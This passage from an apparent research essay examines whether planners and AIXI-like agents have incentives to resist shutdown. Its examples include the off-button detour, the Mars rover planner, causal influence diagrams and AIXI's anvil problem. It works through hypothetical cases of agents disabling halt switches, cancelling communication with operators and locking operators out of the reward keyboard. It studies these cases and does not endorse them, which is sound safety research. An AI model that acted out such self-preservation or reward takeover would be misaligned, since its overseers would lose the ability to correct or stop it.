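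Thorstad also considers replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. Suppose the agent can stay in any of three states outside Dreamland or 97 inside it. If all the rewards differ, ending up in Dreamland is optimal in 97% of the ways to rearrange them. If one accepts that most agents would go there, designers have an easy fix. One could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the 97 ways of counting sheep are much the same and value them similarly. In that case, Thorstad argues, counting states was never a good way to predict whether agents avoid shutdown.

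The off-button example supports the second answer. If the operator's halt sends the agent to Dreamland, and all 97 states there are worth nothing, going straight is still worth 0.328 and the detour 0.531. The agent avoids Dreamland because its goal is elsewhere, however many states Dreamland has. Thorstad's example undermines the counting argument, but it does not give designers a way to make an agent with an ordinary goal accept shutdown.

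Thorstad's last objection is that rearranging an agent's values reveals little about what the agent will do. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other outcome at 2 or less will shut itself down, even if most rearrangements of those numbers would lead it to stay on. The worry may be that training could easily have given the agent one of those other arrangements. Thorstad compares this to his own preference for helping an old lady across the street over robbing her. He could commit many crimes against her, so many rearrangements of his values would favour crime, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become a criminal, because upbringing, like training, makes some values far more likely than others.

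Turner and colleagues concede that some rearrangements may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They also warn that their proof covers only optimal policies, while trained policies are rarely optimal. Turner's thesis extends the results to many other decision-making procedures whose parameters can be changed to redirect them towards different outcomes. It also shows that a larger proportion of parameter settings lead to power-seeking when more power is at stake. This addresses the restriction to optimal policies but not Thorstad's objection, because the proportion of possible settings that lead to power-seeking is not the probability that training will produce one of them.

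A more convincing reply does not rely on counting. The agent in the off-button example has a single, ordinary goal, and that is enough to make disabling the halt worthwhile. Thorstad's agent shuts itself down because it places a high value on being off. Designers might give a system such a value, or a system might learn from human examples to accept shutdown. But if a system's goal concerns only the task, and its model includes both the shutdown and an easy way to prevent it, preventing the shutdown will score higher. How often real systems meet those conditions has to be settled empirically, not by the theorem.

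### A rover that schedules its own sleep

Some planners that control real machines include those machines in their models. One runs on Perseverance, NASA's Mars rover, and decides when the rover carries out activities, heats its equipment, shuts down and wakes up. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) developed the planner, and Gaines (2025), in *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner*, reports that it became part of standard operations in October 2023.

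The planner's main purpose is to save time and energy. Rover operators traditionally gave each activity a fixed start time and a generous amount of time to finish. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) reports that activities on an earlier rover finished more than 20% early on average, and that the rover wasted energy by staying awake until the next one was due. Perseverance's planner can revise the schedule as the day goes on.

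The rover's operators send the planner a list of activities with priorities and constraints. The planner takes the activities in order of priority, finds a permissible time for each, and does not change earlier placements. It checks which times are permissible by projecting the battery charge, the power demand and whether the rover will be awake or asleep.

The rover's battery can gain charge only while the rover sleeps. *Scheduling with Complex Consumptive Resources for a Planetary Rover* (2020) explains that the nuclear generator runs constantly, though the computer uses more energy than the generator supplies whenever it is awake, even when idle. But the rover must be awake for most activities and to run the planner. It must also stay asleep for a minimum time after each shutdown, because switching on and off too often causes wear.

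Suppose the rover's charge is at 50% and must not fall below 40%. It drops by 5 percentage points for each hour of activity and rises by 5 for each hour of sleep. A three-hour activity starting now would leave the charge at 35%, which is too low. If the rover slept for an hour first, the activity would end at exactly 40%. The planner can therefore schedule the activity an hour later and leave the rover asleep until then. Turning the rover off to gather a resource in this way is instrumental behaviour.

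The planner also allows for its own running time. *Using a Model of Scheduler Runtime to Improve the Effectiveness of Scheduling* (Bhaskaran, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) describes a design that allows 60 seconds for each run. This sets a "commit window". Any activity due to start within that minute goes ahead under the old schedule, and the new schedule can change only what comes later. Otherwise the planner might, for example, move an activity to a time that had already passed when it finished calculating.

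Bhaskaran and colleagues expected about 15 runs per Martian day. At a minute each, these would take up around 8% of the rover's roughly 183 minutes of usable time. In their simulations, predicting each run's length from the battery charge and the number of activities, or from the length of the previous run alone, was more accurate than assuming a fixed 60 seconds. Gaines reports that the planner completed more than 6,500 runs in its first year on Mars, averaging six seconds each.

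The planner identifies its hardware in the sense defined earlier, because its predictions about when the computer will be awake change with the schedule it is considering. Its running time limits which schedules it can produce, through the commit window, but the planner does not choose between schedules by how long they would take to compute. The operators supply its goals and limits, but the resources Gaines lists, such as time, energy and data volume, do not include what the operators might do next.

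This self-inclusion seems to have caused no trouble. In its first year the planner carried out more than 200 plans and added nearly 800 metres to the distance the rover drove. Gaines lists five anomaly reports involving software flaws, two of which led to the loss of an activity. The problems he describes are ordinary, such as an activity the planner failed to schedule and a plan file it rejected.

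The simplest explanation is that the shutdowns in the planner's model help it complete its tasks. Sleep is temporary, and the rover wakes with more charge. JPL (2025) lists waking among the events that trigger a new run of the planner. The planner therefore loses only some time during a shutdown, unlike an agent in the off-button example, which loses everything when the operator halts it.

The planner also has no actions for resisting its operators. It can start and stop activities and heating, and request that the rover sleep or wake. It cannot change the communication windows, the periods set aside for contact with other spacecraft or Earth. Its sleep and wake requests go through the same software as commands from Earth, and that software checks that sleep will not interfere with the windows. Other software monitors temperatures, power use and battery charge, and protects the rover from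 both the planner's mistakes and human ones.

The planner's simple search may also help, since a program that does not look ahead or reconsider its choices is unlikely to find an elaborate way around a restriction. But the detour in the off-button example took only two steps, so simple search is weaker protection than the lack of suitable moves.

Suppose JPL allowed the planner to cancel communication windows, and added to its model a 20% chance that a message received in the next window would end the current plan. An important activity scheduled for after the window would then have an 80% chance of going ahead, or 100% if the planner cancelled the window. If the planner ranked schedules by the chance of completing important activities, and nothing else counted against cancelling, it would cut off contact with its operators. Its domain would still be closed, because every state would describe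 only one rover and its schedule.

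## The argument that a planner cannot protect what it does not represent

The rover's planner would have no reason to cancel a communication window if its model did not predict what a message might do to the plan. The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The program chooses the plan that scores best on its own predictions.
2. Its predictions cover only the variables that its model represents.
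3. No represented variable stands for the program's continued running or depends on it.
4. Therefore, the program never chooses a plan because that plan keeps it running.

Let f(p) be the list of values that the model predicts for plan p, and let U be the function that scores such lists. The program chooses the plan with the highest U(f(p)). Let K(p) record whether the program would actually still be running after plan p. If the premises are true, K influences neither f nor U. So if K were reversed for every plan, so that plans that keep the program running shut it down and vice versa, the predictions, the scores and the choice would all be the same. The conclusion uses "because" in this counterfactual sense.

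The chosen plan may still keep the program running by coincidence. A planner might schedule repairs to a power line because a hospital needs the electricity, and the same line might supply the planner's computer. It would schedule the same repairs even if its computer were on another continent.

### Incentives as paths in a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) formalises this reasoning with causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, a square stands for a decision, a diamond for what the agent is trying to maximise, and a circle for anything else. Arrows show direct causal influence. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) states that Y cannot causally depend on X if no chain of arrows leads from X to Y.

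Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and scores a point for each click. The choice of posts affects clicks directly, and it also affects the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. A chain of arrows therefore runs from the decision through the user's opinions to the score, and the system may learn to stir up strong emotions because emotional users are easier to predict. They call this an instrumental control incentive, which an agent has on a variable if it can gain by using its decision to influence that variable.

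The agent must be able to influence the variable as well as benefit from it. The recommender would also benefit from choosing its users' original opinions, but no arrow leads from its decision to those opinions. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticises an earlier definition for including events that an agent cannot feasibly bring about.

For example, a delivery company's planner might run in a data centre that will lose mains power tonight. The planner has one spare lorry today, which can either make an extra parcel round or take diesel to the data centre's generator. The extra round would add 10 parcels to today's 100. Tomorrow the drivers will deliver 100 parcels if the planner is running and 60 if it isn't. The planner's model does not represent the planner, so it predicts 100 for tomorrow in either case.

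| Job for the spare lorry | Today | Tomorrow, in reality | Tomorrow, as predicted | Real total | Predicted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra parcel round | 110 | 60 | 100 | 170 | 210 |
| Diesel for the generator | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |

The true diagram has a square for the lorry's job. Arrows lead from it to two circles, one for today's parcels and one for whether the planner is running tomorrow. An arrow leads from the second circle to tomorrow's parcels, and arrows lead from both parcel counts to a diamond for the total.

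Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe a test for the incentive in *Incentives from a causal perspective*. The test splits the agent's decision into two copies, one that acts only through the variable in question and one that acts in every other way. The variable carries an incentive if changing the first copy changes the agent's result. Here the best plan is to deliver the diesel, for a total of 200. If the copy that acts only through the planner switches to the extra round, the generator gets no diesel and the planner goes down, while today's deliveries stay at 100. The total falls to 160, so the incentive exists.

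The formal definition expresses the same comparison. Let X be the variable, d some other decision, and X_d the value X would take under d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U],

where U is the agent's utility, E is the average over everything uncertain, and the agent's observations are the same on both sides.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on X if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility. If the chain exists, some set of numbers would produce the incentive, but the actual numbers may not. For example, the drivers might deliver 100 parcels tomorrow with or without the planner. The argument about self-exclusion needs only the other half of the theorem, which is that no numbers can produce the incentive without the chain.

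The theorem also excludes side effects. Every optimal policy might affect X in the same way, but if X has no influence on utility, there is no incentive on X. In the power line example, keeping the planner's computer on is a side effect of the repair, because nothing the planner is scored on depends on the computer.

### The planner's diagram and the true one

In the true diagram, a chain runs from the lorry's job through the running planner to the total. The planner's own diagram leaves out the running planner, so nothing connects the lorry's job to tomorrow's parcels. The planner chooses the extra round, expecting 210 parcels, but the company delivers 170.

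The diagram that predicts a system's behaviour depends on how the system makes its choices. Everitt and colleagues want to predict how systems will behave after training in a given environment. Training can reward a system for effects that nobody put into a model, so they need a diagram of the real causal relationships. They list this as a limitation because those relationships may be unknown. But a planner that only compares its own predictions follows its own diagram, even where that diagram is wrong.

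In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt define an agent's subjective causal model as the one that describes its choices in different scenarios. If the delivery planner picks the extra round whether or not a power cut is due, its subjective model has no arrow from the power supply to tomorrow's parcels. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent that does not know the true causal model, acts on its beliefs about it, and revises those beliefs after partly observing the results. A delivery planner that did this might notice that it keeps falling 40 parcels short after power cuts, correct its mistake, and start sending diesel.

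A designer can also make the two diagrams differ on purpose. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) specifies an agent with one diagram for the "learning world", where it really acts, and another for the "planning world", where it works out what to do. Pressing the stop button stops the agent permanently in the learning world but has no effect on it in the planning world. The agent therefore has "no direct incentive" to use resources to keep people away from the button.

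Holtman argues that people confuse the two worlds when they object that a sufficiently intelligent agent would notice that the button reduces its reward and remove it. The agent's reward function applies only in the planning world, where the button does not reduce its reward. Greater intelligence would help the agent find better plans for that world, but removing the button would not increase its reward there.

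This reply is convincing if the extra intelligence goes into the search. A planner that searches a thousand times as many routes will still predict 100 parcels for tomorrow, whether or not it will be running then. But extra intelligence might instead improve the part of the system that builds the model. Holtman's design then works only if the false assumption about the button survives those improvements.

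### Solving a problem and steering the world

A program's predictions cover only the variables it represents. But the program is also a physical process, and its physical effects are not limited to what it predicts. Joar Skalse's post *Two senses of "optimizer"* (2019) started a dispute about whether this matters.

Skalse argues that people use "optimizer" for two different things. One is a program that solves a computational problem, such as a SAT solver or a linear program solver. The other is a system that pushes its environment in a particular direction, as people do. Neither implies the other. A linear program solver maximises a quantity under linear constraints, but if someone connected it to the controls of a game, there would usually be no reason to expect its output to push the game in any particular direction. A simple learning agent that keeps a table of how well each action has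 worked would learn to steer the game, but it runs no optimisation algorithm internally.

Skalse uses the distinction to criticize a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* about software that plans its own search for a solution, deciding where to look and how to use its computing power. Bostrom says the software might find a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and eliminating people who could interrupt it. Skalse objects that Bostrom doesn't explain how a program that is very good at solving problems becomes one that acts on the world.

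The objection is fair. Managing a search well does not by itself bring people or purchases into the search space. The metareasoning programs described earlier can choose only among computations. Bostrom's software would need a model in which buying computers speeds up its work and people can interrupt it. Such software may well exist one day, but it would not satisfy the third premise, which excludes these facts from the model.

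A commenter on Skalse's post rejects the distinction. The commenter argues that running an algorithm is always a physical process, in which a computer's states correspond to the algorithm's steps. On this view, a SAT solver finds a solution by rearranging the matter inside its computer, so it is already optimising its environment. Only engineering keeps its effects within the intended limits, and the commenter holds that some always extend beyond them.

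Skalse anticipated a similar objection and answered it by comparing two computers. One solves very large linear programs very quickly, while the other solves linear programs and also tries to prevent people from turning it off. The two are clearly different, and the first might even be the better solver. Another participant in the thread adds that every running computer changes its surroundings somehow, but that optimising those surroundings means systematically bringing about a particular state.

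The commenter is right that a program can affect things it does not represent. A SAT solver draws power and gives off heat, and it can crash other programs by using up memory. But such effects matter to the argument only if they change how the program scores its options, and in the solver's case they do not.

Hardware can affect the scores by accident. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* gives the example of a race condition, a bug in which a result depends on which of two processes finishes first. Such a bug could leak information about the physical computer into a world model. By itself, though, the leak would act much like the noise in Stockfish's draw scores, which the search cannot exploit, and would not indicate which plan keeps the computer on.

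Skalse's two computers show that skill at solving problems is different from a tendency to stay on, but not which of the two computers a given solver resembles. Skalse accepts this, and wrote in reply to the commenter that it takes careful examination to tell whether the distinction fails in a given case.

The thread describes one leak that would threaten the argument. A commenter imagines a program that searches for other programs that could answer a question quickly. One of these might make the computer emit radio signals that reach a nearby router, then break into a bank account and order faster hardware. This program would finish sooner than one that simply started calculating.

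If the search finds this candidate by predicting how long it will take, then its model must cover routers, banks and its own hardware, and the third premise is false. If it finds the candidate by running and timing it, the first premise is false, because the score is measured rather than predicted and the search needs no world model.

A less dramatic version could easily happen. A search for fast sorting programs runs on a shared computer. One candidate takes 10 seconds. Another takes up so much memory that other people's programs stall, and it finishes in 6 seconds. A search that times its candidates will choose the second, and so acquire memory that it does not represent. If the search counted each program's steps instead, slowing other people's programs would not improve a candidate's score. A later comment in the thread suggests this sort of remedy, a fixed formula that estimates speed.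 Trial and error is far less likely to find the bank robbery, because many actions must succeed before it saves any time.

### Self-protection under another name

The third premise excludes variables that depend on the program's running, but these can be hard to recognise. *Building selfless agents to avoid instrumental self-preservation* (2023), a post by the pseudonymous author blallo, first claims that an agent cannot pursue self-preservation without referring to itself. It then acknowledges an exception, which is that a language model might decide to "prevent internet outages" to preserve itself, even though the decision does not mention the model.

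Whether this refutes the argument depends on why the planner's model treats outages as harmful. In a variation on the delivery example, an internet outage reduces the company's deliveries by 40 parcels, 5 because customers cannot place orders and 35 because the planner goes offline too. Preventing the outage would take staff away from deliveries and reduce the total by 20 parcels.

If the designer wrote the model by hand and thought only of the customers, the outage appears in the model only as a loss of 5 parcels. The planner lets the outage happen, since preventing it would mean losing more. If prevention meant losing only 3 parcels, the planner would prevent the outage and protect itself in the process. But it would do the same if it ran on a computer that didn't need the internet, so the argument's conclusion still holds.

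If the model learned from delivery records, it predicts that the outage will cause a loss of 40. The planner then accepts a loss of 20 to prevent the outage, and most of the benefit comes from keeping the planner running. If the planner had run on a computer that didn't need the internet, the records would have shown a loss of 5, and it would have let the outage happen. So the planner chooses the plan because the plan keeps it running, although its model has no variable called "planner". The third premise is false here because the predicted number of parcels depends on whether the planner is running.

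In the true diagram, arrows lead from the internet to the running planner and from the planner to the parcels. If a designer deletes the planner but the model learns from the same records, the model will have an arrow straight from the internet to the parcels. This arrow has the same effect as the original two, so deleting the planner from the model does not remove its influence.

A learned score can have the same effect. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an actor-critic system, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them. By their single-decision test, the actor has no instrumental control incentive on the state of the world. But the critic learns to predict the reward that actions bring, so the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the world to get more reward. They list as an open question exactly when a system has an incentive to use one observation as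 a proxy for another variable.

A proxy can also be another machine. The post on selfless agents describes a hypothetical case in which two agents have tasks that include protecting each other. Each guards the other without realising that it is guarded in return, and assumes that the other is protecting some unknown third machine. Both stay on, and each needs only a description of the other.

In the planning world of Holtman's design, the stop button really has no effect on the agent, so the design avoids the mistake of merely deleting a name. But the people in that world still behave like real people. Holtman describes a paperclip-making agent that considers threatening to kill everyone unless they help. Its model may predict that the threat will work better if people cannot reach the stop button, in which case its plan would begin by blocking access to it.

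The argument's conclusion is still true of this agent. The agent blocks the button to make people give in, and it would do so even though its planning world treats being stopped as harmless. Yet its operators can no longer use their off switch. Holtman calls the incentive to block the button an "indirect incentive" and notes that it would disappear if the model predicted that the operators would win every race to the button.

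### A formula that describes the world but not the solver

A program can satisfy all three premises and still produce dangerous plans. One commenter on Skalse's post imagined encoding the world's dynamics as a SAT formula and using an extremely powerful solver to find actions that would achieve a goal. The commenter first thought this would count as optimising the world, but when asked about a solver that finds the plan without carrying it out, leaned towards calling it a mere problem solver, though the plan's contents are the same under either description.

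A very small formula is enough to show the problem. A contractor has two days to build a bridge and has no steel. The formula contains these facts and rules:

- At the start there is no steel and no bridge.
- At the end of day 2 there is a bridge.
- The contractor can build on a given day only if there was steel at the start of that day.
- There is a bridge at the end of a day only if there was one before or the contractor built it that day.
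- The contractor has steel at the end of a day only if there was some before or the contractor took it that day from the hospital being built next door.

Each rule becomes a clause, a list of statements of which at least one must be true. The rule about building on day 2, for example, becomes

¬build₂ ∨ steel₁,

which means that either the contractor does not build on day 2 or there is steel at the end of day 1.

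The solver can work out the plan without guessing. There is no steel at the start, so the contractor cannot build the bridge on day 1. The bridge must exist by the end of day 2, so the contractor must build it that day. That requires steel at the end of day 1, and the only way to get it is to take it from the hospital, so every solution to the formula includes the theft.

Two more clauses produce resistance to shutdown. Inspectors will halt the work on day 2 unless somebody blocks the road on day 1:

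¬build₂ ∨ ¬halted₂
halted₂ ∨ block₁

The contractor has to build on day 2, so the work cannot be halted and somebody has to block the road. The plan now takes resources and keeps the inspectors away, and both steps serve the contractor. No variable represents the solver, its computer or the people who operate it.

The person writing the formula can forbid theft by adding the clause ¬take₁. The solver will then report that no solution exists. If the formula also allows the contractor to buy steel, the solver will return a plan that buys it. But if the writer adds the option to buy but omits ¬take₁, the solver may return a plan that buys steel, steals it, or does both. An ordinary SAT solver does not rank solutions, so the result may depend on which variable it tries first.

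A formula for the real world would be far harder to check. It would need a separate variable for each changing fact at each moment, so tracking a million facts every hour for a year would take nearly 9 billion variables. Nobody could read through a solution that long, or be confident they had forbidden everything objectionable.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a more general result for planners that do rank their plans. They call a way of gathering resources a "cheap lunch" if it eventually returns the resources it used, as solar panels do when they generate as much energy as it took to make them. If a planner does not care about a region, and a cheap lunch there would allow a better result elsewhere than any plan that leaves the region's resources alone, then every optimal plan interferes with the region. A planner that does care about the region will still interfere whenever it would gain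 more elsewhere than the most it could lose there.

The planner stands outside all the regions, as it does in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's toy version. They doubt that a powerful planner would skip inhabited land as not worth the effort, because sunlight alone brings each square metre of land roughly 10 million joules a day. Their result assumes that the planner finds the best plan and can carry it out, so a weaker planner may miss the opportunity.

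The SAT solver cannot carry out its own plans. This is a safeguard if a person reads the plan first, because the contractor can refuse to rob a hospital. The safeguard disappears if the plan goes straight to a construction robot. If the solver also runs on that robot's computer, and halting the work means switching the robot off, then "halted₂" stands for the solver's own shutdown. The third premise is then false again, even though the person who wrote the formula was thinking only of a builder.

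In the post proposing selfless agents, blallo similarly concedes that an agent with no concept of itself might still take over the world because that is the best way to achieve its objective. But it would not try to save the company that owns its hardware from bankruptcy, because it would not understand that it depends on that company.

The same omission can lead a planner to destroy itself. If the only steel the contractor could get were the roof beams of the data centre running the solver, and the formula listed those beams as steel, any plan that satisfied the formula would remove them.

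## AIXI, an agent that models the whole world except itself

The bridge formula leaves out the solver because it covers only a few facts about steel, roads and inspectors. AIXI, the earlier example of a searcher absent from an open domain, is a mathematical ideal of intelligence that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. Its hypotheses cover every world that a computer could simulate, but they leave out the computation that chooses AIXI's own actions.

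AIXI acts in steps. At each step it takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. Demski and Garrabrant give its rule for choosing the action at step k, which is easier to read in two lines:

aₖ = arg maxₐₖ Σₒₖᵣₖ … maxₐₘ Σₒₘᵣₘ (rₖ + … + rₘ) W

W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over all programs q with U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

The letters a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, and m is the last step AIXI plans for. Each q is a program that describes a possible environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. U is a universal computer, which can run any program. It runs q with the actions as input, and q returns observations and rewards. W is the total weight of the programs that would return those observations and rewards in response to those actions. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so AIXI favours simple explanations. Programs that contradict what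 AIXI has already seen contribute nothing.

The first line describes a search like Shannon's for chess, with the environment in place of the opponent. AIXI averages over what the environment might return (Σ) instead of assuming the worst. It also assumes it will pick the best action (max) at every step up to m. "Arg max" means the action that achieves the maximum.

Suppose one step remains and only two programs fit AIXI's experience. A 10-bit program gives a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right, and a 12-bit program does the reverse. Their weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹², a ratio of 4 to 1. The expected reward is 0.8 for going left and 0.2 for going right, so AIXI goes left.

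### Why AIXI is not among its own hypotheses

AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and no program computes AIXI. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) describes an environment that helps to show why. The environment works out which of two bits a predictor considers less likely, and outputs that bit. AIXI predicts using a version of Solomonoff induction, which eventually learns to predict any sequence that a program can generate. If Solomonoff induction were a program, this environment would be one too, and Solomonoff induction would have to learn to predict a sequence that always contradicts its predictions. So Solomonoff induction is not a program, and neither is an environment that has to reproduce its calculations.

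In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that even an algorithm that can revise its answer forever will not always settle on AIXI's choices, although one can settle on choices that are almost as good.

A computable approximation of AIXI would avoid this obstacle, but the formula contains a second one. Each program q takes AIXI's actions as input, and AIXI plans its later actions by assuming that it will choose the best one at each step, instead of predicting what it will choose. Even if q described in detail the computer that the approximation runs on, the approximation would still make that assumption.

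By the definition given earlier, AIXI identifies its output, because its predictions depend on the action it is considering. Its hypotheses can also describe its hardware, its operators and its off switch as objects in the world, but they cannot represent its own computation as something the world could alter. AIXI excludes much less than a chess engine does, but its exclusion is more dangerous for its hardware, because AIXI can act on that hardware.

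### The anvil problem

The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that AIXI and a computable version of it would sooner or later "drop an anvil on their own heads" out of curiosity, because neither can represent an outside event changing how it computes. *Anvil Problem*, an entry on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, quotes his prediction.

Suppose a robot runs an approximation of AIXI, has ten steps left, and gets a reward of 0.5 for each step it spends sorting parcels. Pulling a lever gives an immediate reward of 1 but also drops an anvil on the robot's computer. If the robot gives little weight to any hypothesis in which crushing the computer ends its observations and rewards, it expects 1 from the lever and 0.5 from each of the nine remaining steps, a total of 5.5. Sorting parcels for all ten steps would earn 5, so the robot pulls the lever. The anvil crushes the computer,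 and the robot's total reward is 1.

Better information about its hardware may not help AIXI. *The Problem with AIXI* considers a scanner that reports the states of the computer's transistors to AIXI as extra observations. AIXI could then learn how its computations correspond to its physical parts, but the post argues that an agent like AIXI still wouldn't recognise that damage to those parts could damage its reasoning.

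The problem is clearer when the agent survives the damage. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits and make the robot misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

Suppose cleaning a contaminated room is worth 1 if the robot carries out its plan and 0 if it misbehaves, which happens 70% of the time. Cleaning a safe room is worth 0.5. AIXI values the contaminated room at 1 every time, so it keeps choosing that room and earns 0.3 on average. Its history includes the misbehavior, but it treats this as its own bad choices, and its formula assumes that all its later choices will be good.

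One objection is that the anvil problem has little to do with self-representation, since any agent that learns by trial and error can destroy itself if its first mistake is fatal. That could explain the anvil, but not the cleaning robot, which never learns from its mistake despite having plenty of chances.

Wyeth and Hutter have also proposed a repair, which Wyeth calls "hardened AIXI". At every step, this agent recalculates which actions it would have chosen in the past. If these differ from the actions it actually took, it attributes the difference to the environment. The cleaning robot could then learn that contaminated rooms replace its actions with worse ones, and from these minor faults it could infer that an anvil would do something worse. The agent still doesn't model its own computation, but it can now model that computation's failures as events in the world.

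### Taking control of the reward

Even an AIXI that doesn't protect its computer has reasons to gather power. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI would arguably seek power to its creators' detriment, whatever form of reward they chose. They cite work by Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne. AIXI receives its reward through some physical channel, such as a keyboard on which its operators type a score, and that channel is part of the world AIXI models.

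Suppose 100 steps remain and the operators type a score of 0.5 for each step of good work, for a total of 50. AIXI could spend 10 steps taking over the keyboard, scoring nothing, and then enter a 1 at each of the remaining 90 steps. If there is a 60% chance that the operators immediately take the keyboard back and type 0 from then on, the takeover is worth 0.4 × 90 = 36, which is less than honest work. But if AIXI can lock the operators out for good by spending 5 more steps, it will, because the takeover is then worth 85.

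This plan protects the keyboard but not the computer that chose the plan. To come up with it, AIXI only needs to represent people, doors and its input channel, and self-exclusion doesn't remove any of these in an open domain. If the quickest way to lock the door also cut the power to AIXI's own computer, AIXI might well choose it, for the same reason the parcel robot pulls the lever.

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* makes two separate assumptions about an agent modelled closely on AIXI. The first is that the agent has a "delusion box" that lets it change its own inputs at will, which by itself gives a reward-maximising agent a reason to feed itself the highest possible reward. The second is that the agent's code is part of the environment, which can read and rewrite it, and the code is at risk only under this assumption.

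### Death as a missing percept

AIXI's hypotheses are programs that output percepts, each consisting of an observation and a reward. Some of these programs stop producing percepts, either because they halt or because they calculate forever without returning another one. No algorithm can identify all of these programs in advance, so AIXI can't exclude them, and its probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1.

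Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. An agent of this kind chooses each action in response to the latest percept, so if no percept arrives it can never act again. After a history h and an action a, the probability of death is

L(h, a) = 1 − Σₑ ν(e | h, a),

where ν is the environment and e ranges over the possible percepts. If there are two possible percepts, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, the probability of death is 0.1.

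Martin and colleagues prove that this definition is equivalent to a more familiar one, in which the agent enters a death state with probability L, can never leave it, and receives only rewards of 0 there. Every policy has the same value under both definitions, because a policy's value is a sum of rewards weighted by their probabilities, and a percept that never arrives adds nothing to that sum, just like a reward of 0.

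Whether the agent avoids death therefore depends on how its other rewards compare with 0. Two theorems apply when the agent knows its true environment and at least one action has a value other than 0. If no reward is negative, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

For example, suppose an agent can live for ten more steps, earning 0.5 a step, or die now.

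| Rewards | Value of living | Value of dying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 a step while alive, 0 when dead | 5 | 0 |
| Subtract 1 from every living reward | −5 | 0 |
| Subtract 1 from every death-state reward too | −5 | −10 |

The agent lives in the first case and dies in the second. Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices, as the third row shows. But when death is modeled only as missing probability, it has no reward to subtract from, so its value stays at 0.

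Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could use this as a tripwire. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it could, instead of improving itself until it became a threat. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to die would be hard. Their agents are also uncomputable, and they caution that real ones may behave differently.

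These theorems weaken the argument that a planner cannot protect what it does not represent. The argument's third premise was that no represented variable stands for the program's continued running or depends on it. That premise is false if some of AIXI's hypotheses stop producing percepts after a certain action, because its predicted reward then depends on its survival. The hypotheses need no variable for "running" or "dead", and no description of a computer. Martin and colleagues point out that an agent can reason effectively about death without representing it explicitly, let alone in a way its designers could recognise. Searching a model for a variable that stands for shutdown would miss this kind of dependence.

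The parcel robot pulls the lever even though its rewards are positive, but this doesn't contradict the theorem on avoiding death. The theorem applies to an agent that knows which actions will end its percepts, whereas the robot gives almost no weight to hypotheses in which pulling the lever ends them. AIXI's formula allows both kinds of behaviour.

Wyeth and Hutter also doubt that the missing probability represents death. A hypothesis that stops making predictions may just be a poor predictor, and then the missing probability represents ignorance about what comes next. They know of no strong argument that it tends to match the actual chance of dying.

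Their example of a "perilous" environment shows that the interpretation matters. Action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the payment. The reward at step t counts for 2⁻ᵗ of its face value, so the first counts for half, the second for a quarter, and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If a missing percept means death, always taking action 2 is worth

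2 × (¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3,

and the agent plays safe.

Suppose the agent instead treats the gap as ignorance and assumes the worst possible rewards. The lowest reward in this environment is 1, so the agent assumes it will get 1 per step after the interaction ends. This raises the value of action 2 by 2/3 to 4/3, and the agent takes the dangerous action. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two interpretations give the same values if the lowest possible reward is 0.

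### A survivor's estimate of danger

Martin and colleagues prove that, as AIXI learns about its environment, its estimate of the risk of death tends to zero on the path it actually follows, whatever the true risk is.

The proof compares a dangerous environment with a safe twin, which produces the same percepts in the same proportions but never stops producing them. Each time AIXI survives a risk, the safe twin becomes more likely relative to the dangerous environment. Only AIXI's death could be evidence for the dangerous environment, and AIXI cannot learn from its own death.

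Suppose the true risk of death is 10% a step, and AIXI starts with equal probabilities for the two environments and ignores all others. After AIXI survives n steps, the odds on the dangerous environment are 0.9ⁿ to 1. After 20 steps, AIXI gives that environment a probability of 11% and estimates the risk of death at 1.1% a step. After 50 steps its estimate is 0.05%, although the true risk is still 10%.

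This result requires the true environment to be computable. It also depends on how AIXI weights programs by length, so it doesn't extend to every agent that learns from a mixture of hypotheses.

AIXI may keep believing that an action is deadly if it has never tried it. Martin and colleagues give the example of an environment with one safe action and another that amounts to jumping off a cliff. If AIXI never jumps, its experience fits equally well with this environment and an otherwise identical one where jumping is safe, so it may go on believing that a jump would kill it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes the more general limitation that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take.

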